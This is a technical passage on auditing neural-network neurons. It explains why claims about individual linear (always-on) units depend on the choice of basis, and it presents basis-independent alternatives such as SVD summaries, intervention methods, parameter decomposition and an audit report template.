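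An auditor can test for correlation by comparing the original units with random rotations of them, using the same concepts and threshold for both. If the original axes are no better than a random choice, they have a 1 in 20 chance of matching more concepts than every one of 19 random rotations. The auditor should first rescale the units to equal variance, since a single large unit could otherwise dominate every mixture. It also makes sense to score each unit's lowest activations as well as its highest, because the sign of a linear unit is arbitrary. The final scores should come from data not used to choose the labels.

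The auditor can test whether the computation depends on the original axes, one per unit, by rotating the group and compensating with bias shifts and new outgoing weights, as described earlier. If the outputs stay the same on new inputs, it does not. A group that has passed the folding test does not need this test, because the folded matrix and constant are the same in every basis. If the outputs change even though all the new units stay on, at least one of the original units must switch. For a layer of switching units, the auditor can retrain the later layers after the rotation, as Brown and colleagues did, to see whether they can adapt.

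## Which neuron-level audit claims fail for linear units

A claim about what a network computes should hold for every version of the network that gives the same outputs on the data. Many claims about single linear units fail this test because mixing the units changes the evidence without changing the outputs. "This neuron's activation correlates with X" is still true of the weights the auditor examined, but "No neuron responds to X, so the model does not represent it" can be false even if every measurement behind it is correct.

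### "This neuron detects X"

Auditors usually support claims about a unit by citing the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is reasonable for a ReLU unit that is on for 2% of inputs. The unit outputs zero on the other 98%, so the top 2% contain everything it contributes. A linear unit has no such threshold, so raising its activation by one changes the block's output by the same amount whether the activation was low, average or high.

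If x₁ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, the 10% of inputs that most activate the unit x₁ + 5 from the earlier example account for 18% of its total effect on the output, measured relative to its average activation. The 10% that activate it least account for another 18%, and the inputs in between account for 64%. In the equivalent network where the unit computes 5 − x₁, the inputs that activated it least now activate it most.

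Even neurons not selected for linearity affect the network's output over most of their activation range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on accuracy and loss across 50,000 images. For each unit, they ranked the images by how strongly they activated it. The table shows how much of a unit's total effect came from the highest-ranked images.

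| Images included | First layer | Last stage | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

In the first layer, strong and weak activations matter almost equally. Later layers depend more on strong activations, but the top 100 images, the only ones some automated description methods use, still account for only 2% of the effect. Weaker activations may also have a different cause. For example, one unit in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

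Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. On ResNet-50, activations predicted from these descriptions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. For linear units, such descriptions cover the full range but give no reason to prefer the network's own units over mixtures of them. Adding the weighted sums for u₁ and u₂ gives a description of u₁ + u₂, which could be a unit in an equivalent network.

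A linear unit's maximum and minimum are not enough to predict its other values. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves that, for affine functions of two or more inputs, one can't reliably tell whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum, even if one knows both values and where they occur. For example, when inputs range from −3 to 3, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 5 and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 5 both have a maximum of 8 at x₁ = x₂ = 3 and a minimum of 2 at x₁ = x₂ = −3. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, the first gives 7.4 and the second 2.6.

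People also find convincing patterns in arbitrary directions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final-layer output of the language model BERT, whose coordinates have no activation function. Two annotators read the ten sentences with the highest values along each coordinate and each random direction, as well as random sets of sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 coordinates and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets.

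The patterns also changed with the dataset. For one coordinate, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space and that neighbouring sentences resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to have something in common.

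The same could happen with a linear unit, whose top inputs are those furthest along its weight vector. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that top-activating examples show only correlation and cannot on their own identify a network's basic units of computation.

For a linear unit, the claim therefore reduces to a correlation on the stated data, unless the original axes match the concept better than random rotations do. The auditor should also read the lowest activations. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, built a dashboard for a model in which both signs carry meaning. It shows the strongest positive and negative activations side by side, with a separate automatic description for each.

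### "This neuron matters"

Ablation measures an effect instead of relying on someone's reading of examples, but for a linear unit the result depends on the basis. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example are independent and uniform between −3 and 3, so u₁ and u₂ each have variance 3. The output 2u₁ + u₂ has variance 4 · 3 + 3 = 15. Fixing u₁ at its mean removes 12 of this and fixing u₂ removes 3, so unit 1 appears four times as important as unit 2.

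After the 45-degree rotation, the two new units are still uncorrelated, and each still has variance 3. Their outgoing weights are 3/√2 and −1/√2, so ablating the first removes 13.5 from the output variance and ablating the second removes 1.5, a ratio of nine to one.

A third basis consists of (2u₁ + u₂)/√5 and (2u₂ − u₁)/√5, with a bias shift to keep the second unit on. The first unit is proportional to the output and has outgoing weight √5, while the second has outgoing weight zero. Ablating the first therefore removes all 15, and ablating the second removes nothing. Other rotations produce every split in between, including 7.5 each.

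The two effects add up to 15 in every rotated version, but not when the units are mixed in other ways. The next table gives the mean squared change in the output when each unit is fixed at its mean. For uncorrelated units, this equals the variance removed.

| Units | Outgoing weights | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ and u₂ | 2, 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 45-degree rotation | 2.12, −0.71 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
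| Third basis | 2.24, 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| u₁ and u₁ + u₂ | 1, 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 1.1u₂ | 12, −10 | 864 | 663 | 1,527 |

In the last row, the two units are almost identical and their contributions nearly cancel. Ablating either one alone does great damage because nothing then cancels the other's contribution. All five networks compute the same outputs on the data, and ablating both units removes a variance of 15 in each.

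A language model's MLP writes to thousands of coordinates instead of one, which restricts the possible splits. If the units are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², a rotation can move a unit's effect only between σ² times the smallest and σ² times the largest eigenvalue of BᵀB. If the outgoing vectors are perpendicular and equally long, these two limits are equal, so every rotation gives each unit the same effect. But auditors often measure a single number, such as the difference between the scores of two words. If that number responds roughly linearly to the block's output, the units behave as they do in the example with one output.

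Zero-ablation also depends on the bias shift, which is arbitrary even for a single linear unit. The first unit's activation averages 5, so setting it to zero lowers the output by 10 on average. An engineer could add 10 to the unit's bias and subtract 20 from the output bias without changing the network's outputs, but zero-ablation would then lower the output by 30 on average. With a shift of −2 instead of 10, it would lower the output by 6. If the unit computes 5 − x₁ instead, with outgoing weight −2, zero-ablation raises the output by 10, so the unit appears to suppress the output rather than promote it.

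Mean-ablation avoids this problem because the mean moves with the shift. Layers without biases generally don't allow the shift, but zero can still be a strange value for their units, since an always-on ReLU unit never outputs zero on the data, unlike a switching unit, which does so whenever it is off. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such interventions can take a model outside its training distribution and cause unusual behaviour.

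A linear unit's importance can also change when we flip the sign of a switching unit's input and adjust the linear unit's weight to compensate. The earlier three-unit network has two equivalent forms, 2u₁ + u₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂) and 3u₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁). Mean-ablating u₁ causes a mean squared change in output of 12 in the first form and 27 in the second.

### "These neurons carry the behaviour"

Ablating every unit separately is slow, so researchers often estimate each unit's effect with attribution instead. They choose a score, such as the model's preference for one word over another, and multiply each unit's activation by the score's gradient with respect to that activation. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones that match them on the current input and keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

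Sharkey and colleagues note that gradients sometimes approximate a component's true effect poorly. This problem does not arise within a group of linear units, because their activations enter the block's output linearly. But even an exact attribution has to divide the group's total among its units, and that division depends on the basis.

For example, changing the input from (−1, 1) to (1, −2) raises the output of the two-unit network from 14 to 15. In the original basis, the first unit contributes +4 to this increase and the second contributes −3. In the rotated basis, the contributions are −1.5 and +2.5. In the third basis, they are +1 and 0, so a single unit appears to account for the whole increase.

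The size of a circuit can therefore depend on the basis. In their case studies, Arora and colleagues kept a unit only if its attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score. Suppose 40 linear units together supply 10% of the score on a given input. In one basis a single unit could account for the full 10%, while in another each unit could account for 0.25% and none would pass the threshold.

Attribution can also overstate the role of a unit that is always on if the method multiplies the gradient by the full activation, which includes the unit's constant part. At the point (1, −2), the first unit contributes 12 to the output, but 10 of this is its average contribution over all inputs, which cancels out when we compare two inputs.

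Linearity may explain why Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand in their case studies, which used full activations. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers describe them as "always activated" and find them uninformative about the task. They did not test whether the neurons were linear, and a gated unit can be active on every input without being linear. Even if all 12 were linear, no rotation within a layer could mix them with each other, because each is in a different layer.

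### "No neuron responds to X, so the model does not represent it"

A layer of linear units can represent a concept even if no single unit correlates strongly with it. Suppose a layer has 100 linear units with uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and the strength of a concept is proportional to their sum. Each unit then has a correlation of 0.1 with the concept and explains 1% of its variance. An auditor who looks for correlations above 0.5 would find no such units, but the next layer can recover the concept exactly by giving all 100 units the same weight.

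A rotation can then give the sum its own unit, with a correlation of 1. The same search now succeeds, although the network's outputs on the data have not changed. The result depends on how the concept lies relative to the axes, so a failed search does not establish that the layer lacks the concept.

Groups of ordinary units can also encode a property that no member encodes alone. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for such properties in the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They applied independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which data vary independently, to activations from about a million images. Images they generated along these directions changed gradually in the spacing, angle and phase of edges, and in colour contrast.

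To check the method, Dey and colleagues built 28 artificial edge filters that differed in three known properties. Independent component analysis recovered all three, while principal component analysis missed the angle. They conclude that studying the preferred inputs of single neurons is "not sufficient, and sometimes misleading". An auditor searching a layer for X therefore has to include combinations of units before treating a negative result as strong evidence that the layer lacks X.

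### The case for reading neurons anyway

These objections apply in full only to linear units, and most units in a language model may well switch on and off. Li and colleagues counted every unit's activity in one T5 layer and found none that was always on. Evidence that single neurons are useful has also grown, mainly from Arora and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models.

They found compact circuits for verb agreement and also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Circuits made of neurons were about as small and as accurate as circuits made of these features. Using neurons also avoids the error an autoencoder introduces, since it reproduces the original activations only approximately.

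Their case studies show effects of individual neurons. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they multiplied the activation of one late-layer neuron by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. For the Dallas question, they picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles.

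In a set of 10,000 addition problems, the attribution of some neurons depended on the last digit of the sum. One neuron accounted for 3.7% of the score on average when the sum ended in 2, and almost nothing otherwise. This pattern suggests a unit that switches, but a linear unit could produce it too if an earlier layer had already isolated the digit. The automatic descriptions of these neurons generally mention only a broader context, such as numbers or dates, so attribution gave a more precise account of their role. Some descriptions do hint at the digit, such as one that gives years ending in 7 as examples for a neuron that contributed when the sum ended in 7.

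Training can strengthen the link between neurons and concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but greater sparsity makes the models less capable. The constraint favors some axes even for linear units, because most rotations would replace zeros with nonzero weights. These findings provide little evidence about models trained without the constraint.

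### How many linear units would undermine a circuit

Rotation freedom exists once a layer has two linear units, because those two can be mixed with each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, two units are 0.014% of a layer's 14,336. This casts doubt on the interpretation of those two units, but hardly affects a circuit that barely uses them.

An auditor can measure how much of a circuit's effect passes through linear units by fixing those units at their means and checking how much of the behaviour the rest of the circuit still reproduces. All the linear units should be fixed at once, because their separate effects may overlap or cancel. Suppose the full circuit reproduces all of the behaviour and the audit requires 90%. If the switching units alone reproduce 95%, the finding meets the requirement without any claim about the linear units. If they reproduce 50%, half of the effect runs through units whose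 individual roles depend on the basis.

The number of linear units is a less reliable guide. A circuit of 200 randomly sampled units would contain about two linear units if 1% of the model's units were linear, and about 20 if 10% were. But circuits are not random samples, and attribution based on full activations may favour always-on units.

The circuits are small, which is some evidence that linear units with arbitrary axes don't play a large role. If 1% of each Llama layer were linear, a layer would have about 143 such units. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction within this group that has no special relation to the axes. A circuit of 200 units averages about six per layer. Keeping the six linear units closest to the direction would preserve only about a quarter of the signal, and preserving 90% would take more than 60 of the 143.

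The verb-agreement circuits achieve nearly perfect results with only about 200 units in total. So either little of this behaviour passes through large linear groups, or training has aligned the groups' axes with it. In both cases, reading neurons is more defensible for this behaviour than rotation freedom alone would suggest. But the test sentences came from four simple templates, and other behaviours may differ.

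### Claims cover only the data behind them

A unit that is linear on the audit data may still cross its boundary on other inputs, and its axis then matters again. In the two-unit example, the original and rotated networks agree whenever both inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x₁ = −7 and x₂ = 0, the original first unit is off and the original network outputs 5, while both rotated units are still on and their network outputs 1. The original first unit's boundary at x₁ = −5 gives its direction a definite role in the computation, but no input in the audit data reaches that boundary.

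Two audits of the same unit can reach different conclusions and both be correct if they use different kinds of text. For example, a unit may be linear on English prose but switch on source code. Finding that it is linear on prose doesn't refute an earlier study that identified its role using code, but that role doesn't make the unit's axis special when the model processes prose.

A simplified model that closely matches the original model on familiar data may also diverge from it on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second attention layer by projecting its internal vectors onto a few directions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions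 as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

Another simplification, which made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, instead slightly improved the model's performance on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. An auditor who replaces linear units with a matrix therefore can't assume that the simplified network will do worse than the real one on new inputs, or that its failures will reveal the real network's failures.

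Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger when a prediction depended on one exact feature of the context, such as which bracket to close, than when many local clues supported it. *Position* (2026) recommends treating explanations as hypotheses about when a model will succeed or fail, and testing them on a different kind of data from the data that produced them. For a linear unit, one such hypothesis is that its pre-activation stays on the same straight piece in a new language or prompt format.

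An audit report should therefore name the model version, the kinds of text, the prompt format and the range of context lengths behind each claim. Another auditor can check "This unit stayed on at every token position in 40,000 English news articles, in contexts of up to 2,000 tokens", whereas "This unit is linear" is incomplete because it omits the test conditions. The auditor needs to test the unit again if the developer fine-tunes the model or users start sending it source code.

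## What an audit can report instead of single neurons

An auditor can keep neuron-level descriptions for units that switch individually. For a group of linear units, the auditor can report the single matrix and constant that the group computes, because these stay the same however an engineer mixes the units.

### Sorting the units

One pass over the sample can sort all the ReLU units in a layer. The program gives each token position a random 64-bit number. For each unit, it combines the numbers of the positions where the unit is on, using exclusive-or, a bit operation whose result doesn't depend on order. Dead units get zero, and always-on units get the combination of every number in the sample. Any other units that share a result are synchronized. In a layer of 14,336 units, the chance that any two different on/off patterns give the same result by accident is less than one in a hundred billion.

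| Class | Test on the sample | What the audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | On at no position | The number of units |
| Linear | Off at no position | One map for the whole group |
| Synchronized | On at the same positions as another unit | When the block is on, and one map that applies then |
| Individually switching | Everything else | A description of each unit |

A single exception changes a unit's result, so an auditor who allows a tolerance ε should also count how often each unit is on and how often two units differ. For GELU and SiLU units, the auditor should report the linear share and the largest error instead of the count. Gated units count as linear if their gates are nearly constant. Gated units whose gate outputs always match each other form a block, much like synchronized ReLU units.

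### Describing the map of a linear group

On the data, a linear group adds Mx + m to the block's output, where M = BA and m = Ba. In a large language model, M has millions of entries, so a reader also needs a summary. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum

M = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The input directions qᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions pᵢ. Each term multiplies the input's component along qᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and adds the result to the output along pᵢ. The terms come in order of size, and there are at most as many terms as units in the group.

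For example, suppose the units u₁ = x₁ + 5 and u₂ = x₂ + 5 contribute to two outputs, 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂. Then M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and m is (15, 15). The singular values of M are 3, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), and 1, in the direction (0.71, −0.71), and each direction is the same for input and output. The group therefore triples what the two inputs have in common and passes on their difference unchanged. Rotating the two units would change all their weights but not this description.

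The SVD of M treats all input directions as equally common, but in real data they rarely are. The auditor can account for this by decomposing MΣ^½ instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. The output directions are then the principal components of the group's output, and the squared singular values are the variances along them. The table applies this to the same M with three kinds of input.

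| Inputs x₁ and x₂ | Main output direction | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 each, uncorrelated | (0.71, 0.71) | 90% |
| Variance 1 each, correlation −0.9 | (0.71, −0.71) | 68% |
| Variances 4 and 1, uncorrelated | (0.84, 0.54) | 94% |

When the inputs have a strong negative correlation, the shared part that the group triples is small, so their difference becomes the main component. When their variances are unequal, the direction itself rotates. The auditor also has to choose how to weight the output coordinates. The directions therefore depend on a convention, which the audit should state, but M does not. If two singular values are equal, even a fixed convention does not determine their directions uniquely.

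The auditor can get the SVD without building M. For k units, the QR decompositions B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂ reduce the problem to the SVD of the k × k matrix R₁R₂ᵀ.

An audit can answer a question about one particular concept without a decomposition. If c is the strength of the concept on each input, the group's output changes on average by M·Cov(x, c)/Var(c) for each unit increase in c. In the example, if c is x₁, this change is (2, 1) for uncorrelated inputs and (1.1, −0.8) for inputs with correlation −0.9. The result is the same in every basis, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that later layers use the concept.

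M depends on the layer's switching units, because negating a switching unit's incoming weights can leave the network's function unchanged if the linear units compensate. For the earlier network 2u₁ + u₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), M is (2, 1), but for the equivalent network 3u₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁), M is (3, 0). The auditor can report M together with the switching units' weights, or add half of each switching unit's product of outgoing and incoming weights to M, which gives (2.5, 0.5) in both forms.

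### The Interaction Basis

The weighted SVD describes a group's effect on its own block. The Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of synchronized units, chooses directions by their effect on the network's final output. It has three steps:

1. Rotate a layer's activations to their principal components, drop those with no variation, and rescale the others to equal size.
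2. Calculate the gradient of the final output with respect to these coordinates on every input, average the products of the gradients' entries, and rotate to the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix.
3. Drop the directions that have no effect on the output and rescale the rest.

If two versions of a layer differ by an invertible matrix, step 1 reduces the difference to a rotation, and step 2 removes the rotation. The final directions are therefore the same up to sign, unless two eigenvalues are equal. In a network without nonlinearities, the procedure amounts to an SVD of each weight matrix. In the two-unit example, it gives the directions in the table above if the activations are centred and the block's output is the final output.

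A stable set of directions is not necessarily meaningful. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that uses gradients to the next layer instead of the final output. In a CIFAR-10 classifier and a small transformer trained on modular addition, the directions were more relevant to the computation than principal components and interacted more sparsely. In GPT-2 Small and a language model with a million parameters, the directions were no easier to interpret and their interactions stayed fairly dense. One possible reason is that a basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, and language models may represent more features than that.

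### Testing a concept by intervention

An auditor who suspects that a group of neurons carries a particular variable can test this with distributed alignment search (DAS). In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) choose a variable from a simple algorithm that might explain the network. They run the network on two inputs, rotate both activation vectors, copy a few coordinates from one to the other, and rotate back. If those coordinates carry the variable, the network's answer should change as the algorithm's answer does when the variable takes its value from the other input. They use gradient descent to search for the rotation that makes this happen most often, keeping the network's weights fixed.

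Their introductory example is a network of linear units. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the sum is 0.60. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) raises it to 1.54, so the network still answers "false", although the algorithm would answer "true". This mismatch is due only to the choice of axes, though it could be mistaken for evidence that no part of the network stores the first input. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals x₁, and copying it raises the sum to 1.88, which gives the expected "true".

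DAS also helps in networks with nonlinear units. Geiger and colleagues trained ReLU networks to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They tested for an algorithm that starts by checking whether each pair is equal. In some of the networks, interventions using learned rotations always produced the predicted answer, while the best result for groups of whole neurons was 73%.

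A flexible search can also find structure that training didn't put there. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to an untrained network, it found nothing in small hidden layers, but its success rate rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. An auditor should therefore run the same search on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

### Dormant pathways

Intervening on a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a small linear network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have activations x, 0 and x and outgoing weights 0, 2 and 1. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Unit h₁ also varies with the input, but it has no effect because its outgoing weight is 0. The paper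 calls h₂ dormant because its activation is always 0, although it would affect the output if it varied.

Copying the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with input 5 to a run with input 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, although h₃ hasn't changed. This happens because the variation in h₁ has activated the dormant path through h₂.

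They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, two people go somewhere together and one gives something to the other. If John is giving something to Mary, the model should end the sentence with "Mary". Using DAS, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Copying the component along this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero, the reduction was 13.5%. Copying all of the layer's activations made the preference slightly stronger. By contrast, copying the component along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reverses it on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

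The developers of DAS reject the word "illusion" for this effect in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They note that the MLP direction changed the model's predicted name only about 4% of the time, compared with about 70% for the residual-stream direction, and they consider 4% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift from a single component matters even if it seldom changes the top prediction, because several such shifts together would change it. Wu and colleagues also criticize a related experiment on factual knowledge because it learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and a direction is convincing only if it works on examples that weren't used to find it.

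They also argue that the removal test can reject a direction that the network uses. In the small network, the outgoing weights ignore part of h₃. They calculate that copying without that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But they get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length one. Copying a component requires a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output to 5 for both h₃ and the suspicious direction. The test can't tell the two directions apart in this network because there is only one output, so the outgoing weights ignore all but one direction.

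Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their linear network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the suspicious direction the one that carries the input. The same is true within any group of linear units. The distinction is less artificial in GPT-2, because such a change would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other parts of the model.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by intervening on the group's output, Mx + m, instead of its hidden activations. Directions that B maps to zero don't affect this output, and the result doesn't depend on how the units are mixed or scaled. DAS on hidden activations does depend on scaling, because stretching the axes changes which directions are perpendicular and so what stays fixed during copying. Later layers may still contain dormant paths, so the auditor should also copy the group's whole output.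 If copying one direction has a large effect but copying the whole output has none, that direction probably doesn't show how the model normally works.

### Directions that match the vocabulary

ROTATE finds concepts in a neuron's weights without using any data (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, April 2026). It multiplies the neuron's weight vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores, the kurtosis is high, and Avrahamy et al. found that this often indicates a single coherent concept. ROTATE turns the weight vector towards higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens with extreme scores and repeats the search, up to 50 times, to find further concepts.

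Avrahamy and colleagues evaluated the resulting directions by having a language model describe each one and write texts that did and didn't match the description. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Across two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% of features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

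ROTATE works on one neuron at a time, splitting its weight vector into several directions. If the neuron belongs to a linear group, its weight vector depends on an arbitrary basis, and the directions ROTATE finds may depend on it too. An auditor could instead look for directions of high kurtosis in the whole subspace spanned by the group's outgoing weights. When those weights are linearly independent, this subspace is the same in every basis that leaves M unchanged. This is untested, but it would replace an arbitrary choice of axes with one based on the model's vocabulary.

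### Splitting the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts, each of which should matter for only some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tried this on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. The latest version, VPD, appears in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

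Like the SVD, VPD writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms UVᵀ, each with one input direction V and one output direction U. Unlike in the SVD, the directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Training pushes the terms to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded terms must also leave the output unchanged. To enforce this, a second optimizer searches for the most damaging combinations during training.

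The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with GELU units and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 terms remained in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position. Keeping only the needed terms raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached with roughly a tenth of its training compute. The removal condition held only partly. A search for a damaging combination produced a divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Some terms also seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether the input's component along V was strongly positive or strongly negative.

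For a linear group, a change of basis turns the incoming weights A into CA, and each term UVᵀ into (CU)Vᵀ. The input directions V stay the same, so the terms have the same effects in every basis, provided the units stay on when some terms are missing. VPD therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which parts of M matter on which inputs. But it requires a long optimization over the whole model, and the published evidence comes from a model far smaller than those in common use.

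### How much mixing to allow

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla tested whether functions that seem entangled in single neurons separate after mixing. They looked for two sets of coordinates, one for each function, and allowed the units to be reordered, rotated, or transformed by any invertible matrix that isn't too close to singular.

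In recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, researchers deleted each task's set of coordinates and scored how selectively this harmed that task. The tasks included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In image classifiers, they measured how much more often an image's nearest neighbours shared its style in the style coordinates than in the content coordinates, and made the reverse comparison for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

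| Allowed change | Two tasks, tanh network | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so invertible matrices can always fit the training data at least as well as rotations can, but these scores come from new data, where that isn't guaranteed. The image results use nearest neighbours and involve no deletion, so they show what the coordinates contain but not what the network uses. In a similar test on language models, both rotations and invertible matrices separated grammar from meaning much better than reordering did.

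Mixing units can also help separate functions when the units do bend. In the tanh networks, the two tasks separated clearly only after mixing, even though tanh acts on each unit separately and so gives the network a privileged basis. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, groups of whole units already separated the tasks well, with a score of 0.59. An auditor can keep neuron-level descriptions for units that switch individually, but should also search over mixtures before concluding that two functions are inseparable. For a linear group, the search should include all invertible matrices, because the network's function gives no reason to prefer rotations.

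### Describing regions instead of directions

The polytope view describes a network without requiring a choice of directions. The boundaries where ReLU units switch on or off divide the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. No unit switches inside a region, so the network computes a single affine map there, and a list of the regions and their maps describes the network completely.

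The network 2u₁ + u₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂) has two regions within the range where u₁ and u₂ stay on. It computes 3x₁ + 15 where x₁ is larger than x₂, and 2x₁ + x₂ + 15 elsewhere. The equivalent form 3u₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁) has the same regions and maps, so a description by regions and maps is unaffected by sign flips as well as by mixing.

Units that never switch on the data don't divide it into regions, and a linear group contributes the same map, Mx + m, in every region. If four of a layer's eight units are always on, the layer has at most 16 patterns of activity on the data instead of 256. A group of synchronized units creates no more regions that contain data than one of its units would, because they are all on for the same inputs.

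A layer can have too many regions to report one by one. With 100 individually switching units, it can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, and in a large language model almost every token may have its own. GELU and SiLU units don't produce exact regions. Regions are still useful as a check on ReLU blocks. At any input, the auditor can add to M the product of the outgoing and incoming weights of each switching unit that is on. The sum is the block's slope at that input, and it is the same for all equivalent versions of the block.

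### A template for one entry

The example below has invented values for a ReLU language model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Named version, layer 12, 4,096 ReLU units, bfloat16 |
| Distribution | English news articles, contexts of up to 2,000 tokens, no source code |
| Sample | 40,000 articles for sorting, 10,000 others for testing |
| Result of sorting | 310 dead, 120 linear, 14 in synchronized blocks, 3,652 individually switching |
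| Limit on exceptions | Each linear unit is off somewhere in at most 0.03% of articles (95% confidence for all units jointly) |
| Group | The 120 linear units, listed by number |
| Map | M and m in an attached file, with the weights of the switching units |
| Summary of the map | SVD weighted by the covariance of the inputs, with equal weight on all output coordinates; nine components supply 90% of the group's output variance |
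| Error after folding | Loss rises by 0.0004 on the test articles; the largest error occurs in a chess column, quoted in full |
| Effect of fixing the group at its mean | Loss rises by 0.03 |
| Claims about single units in the group | None |
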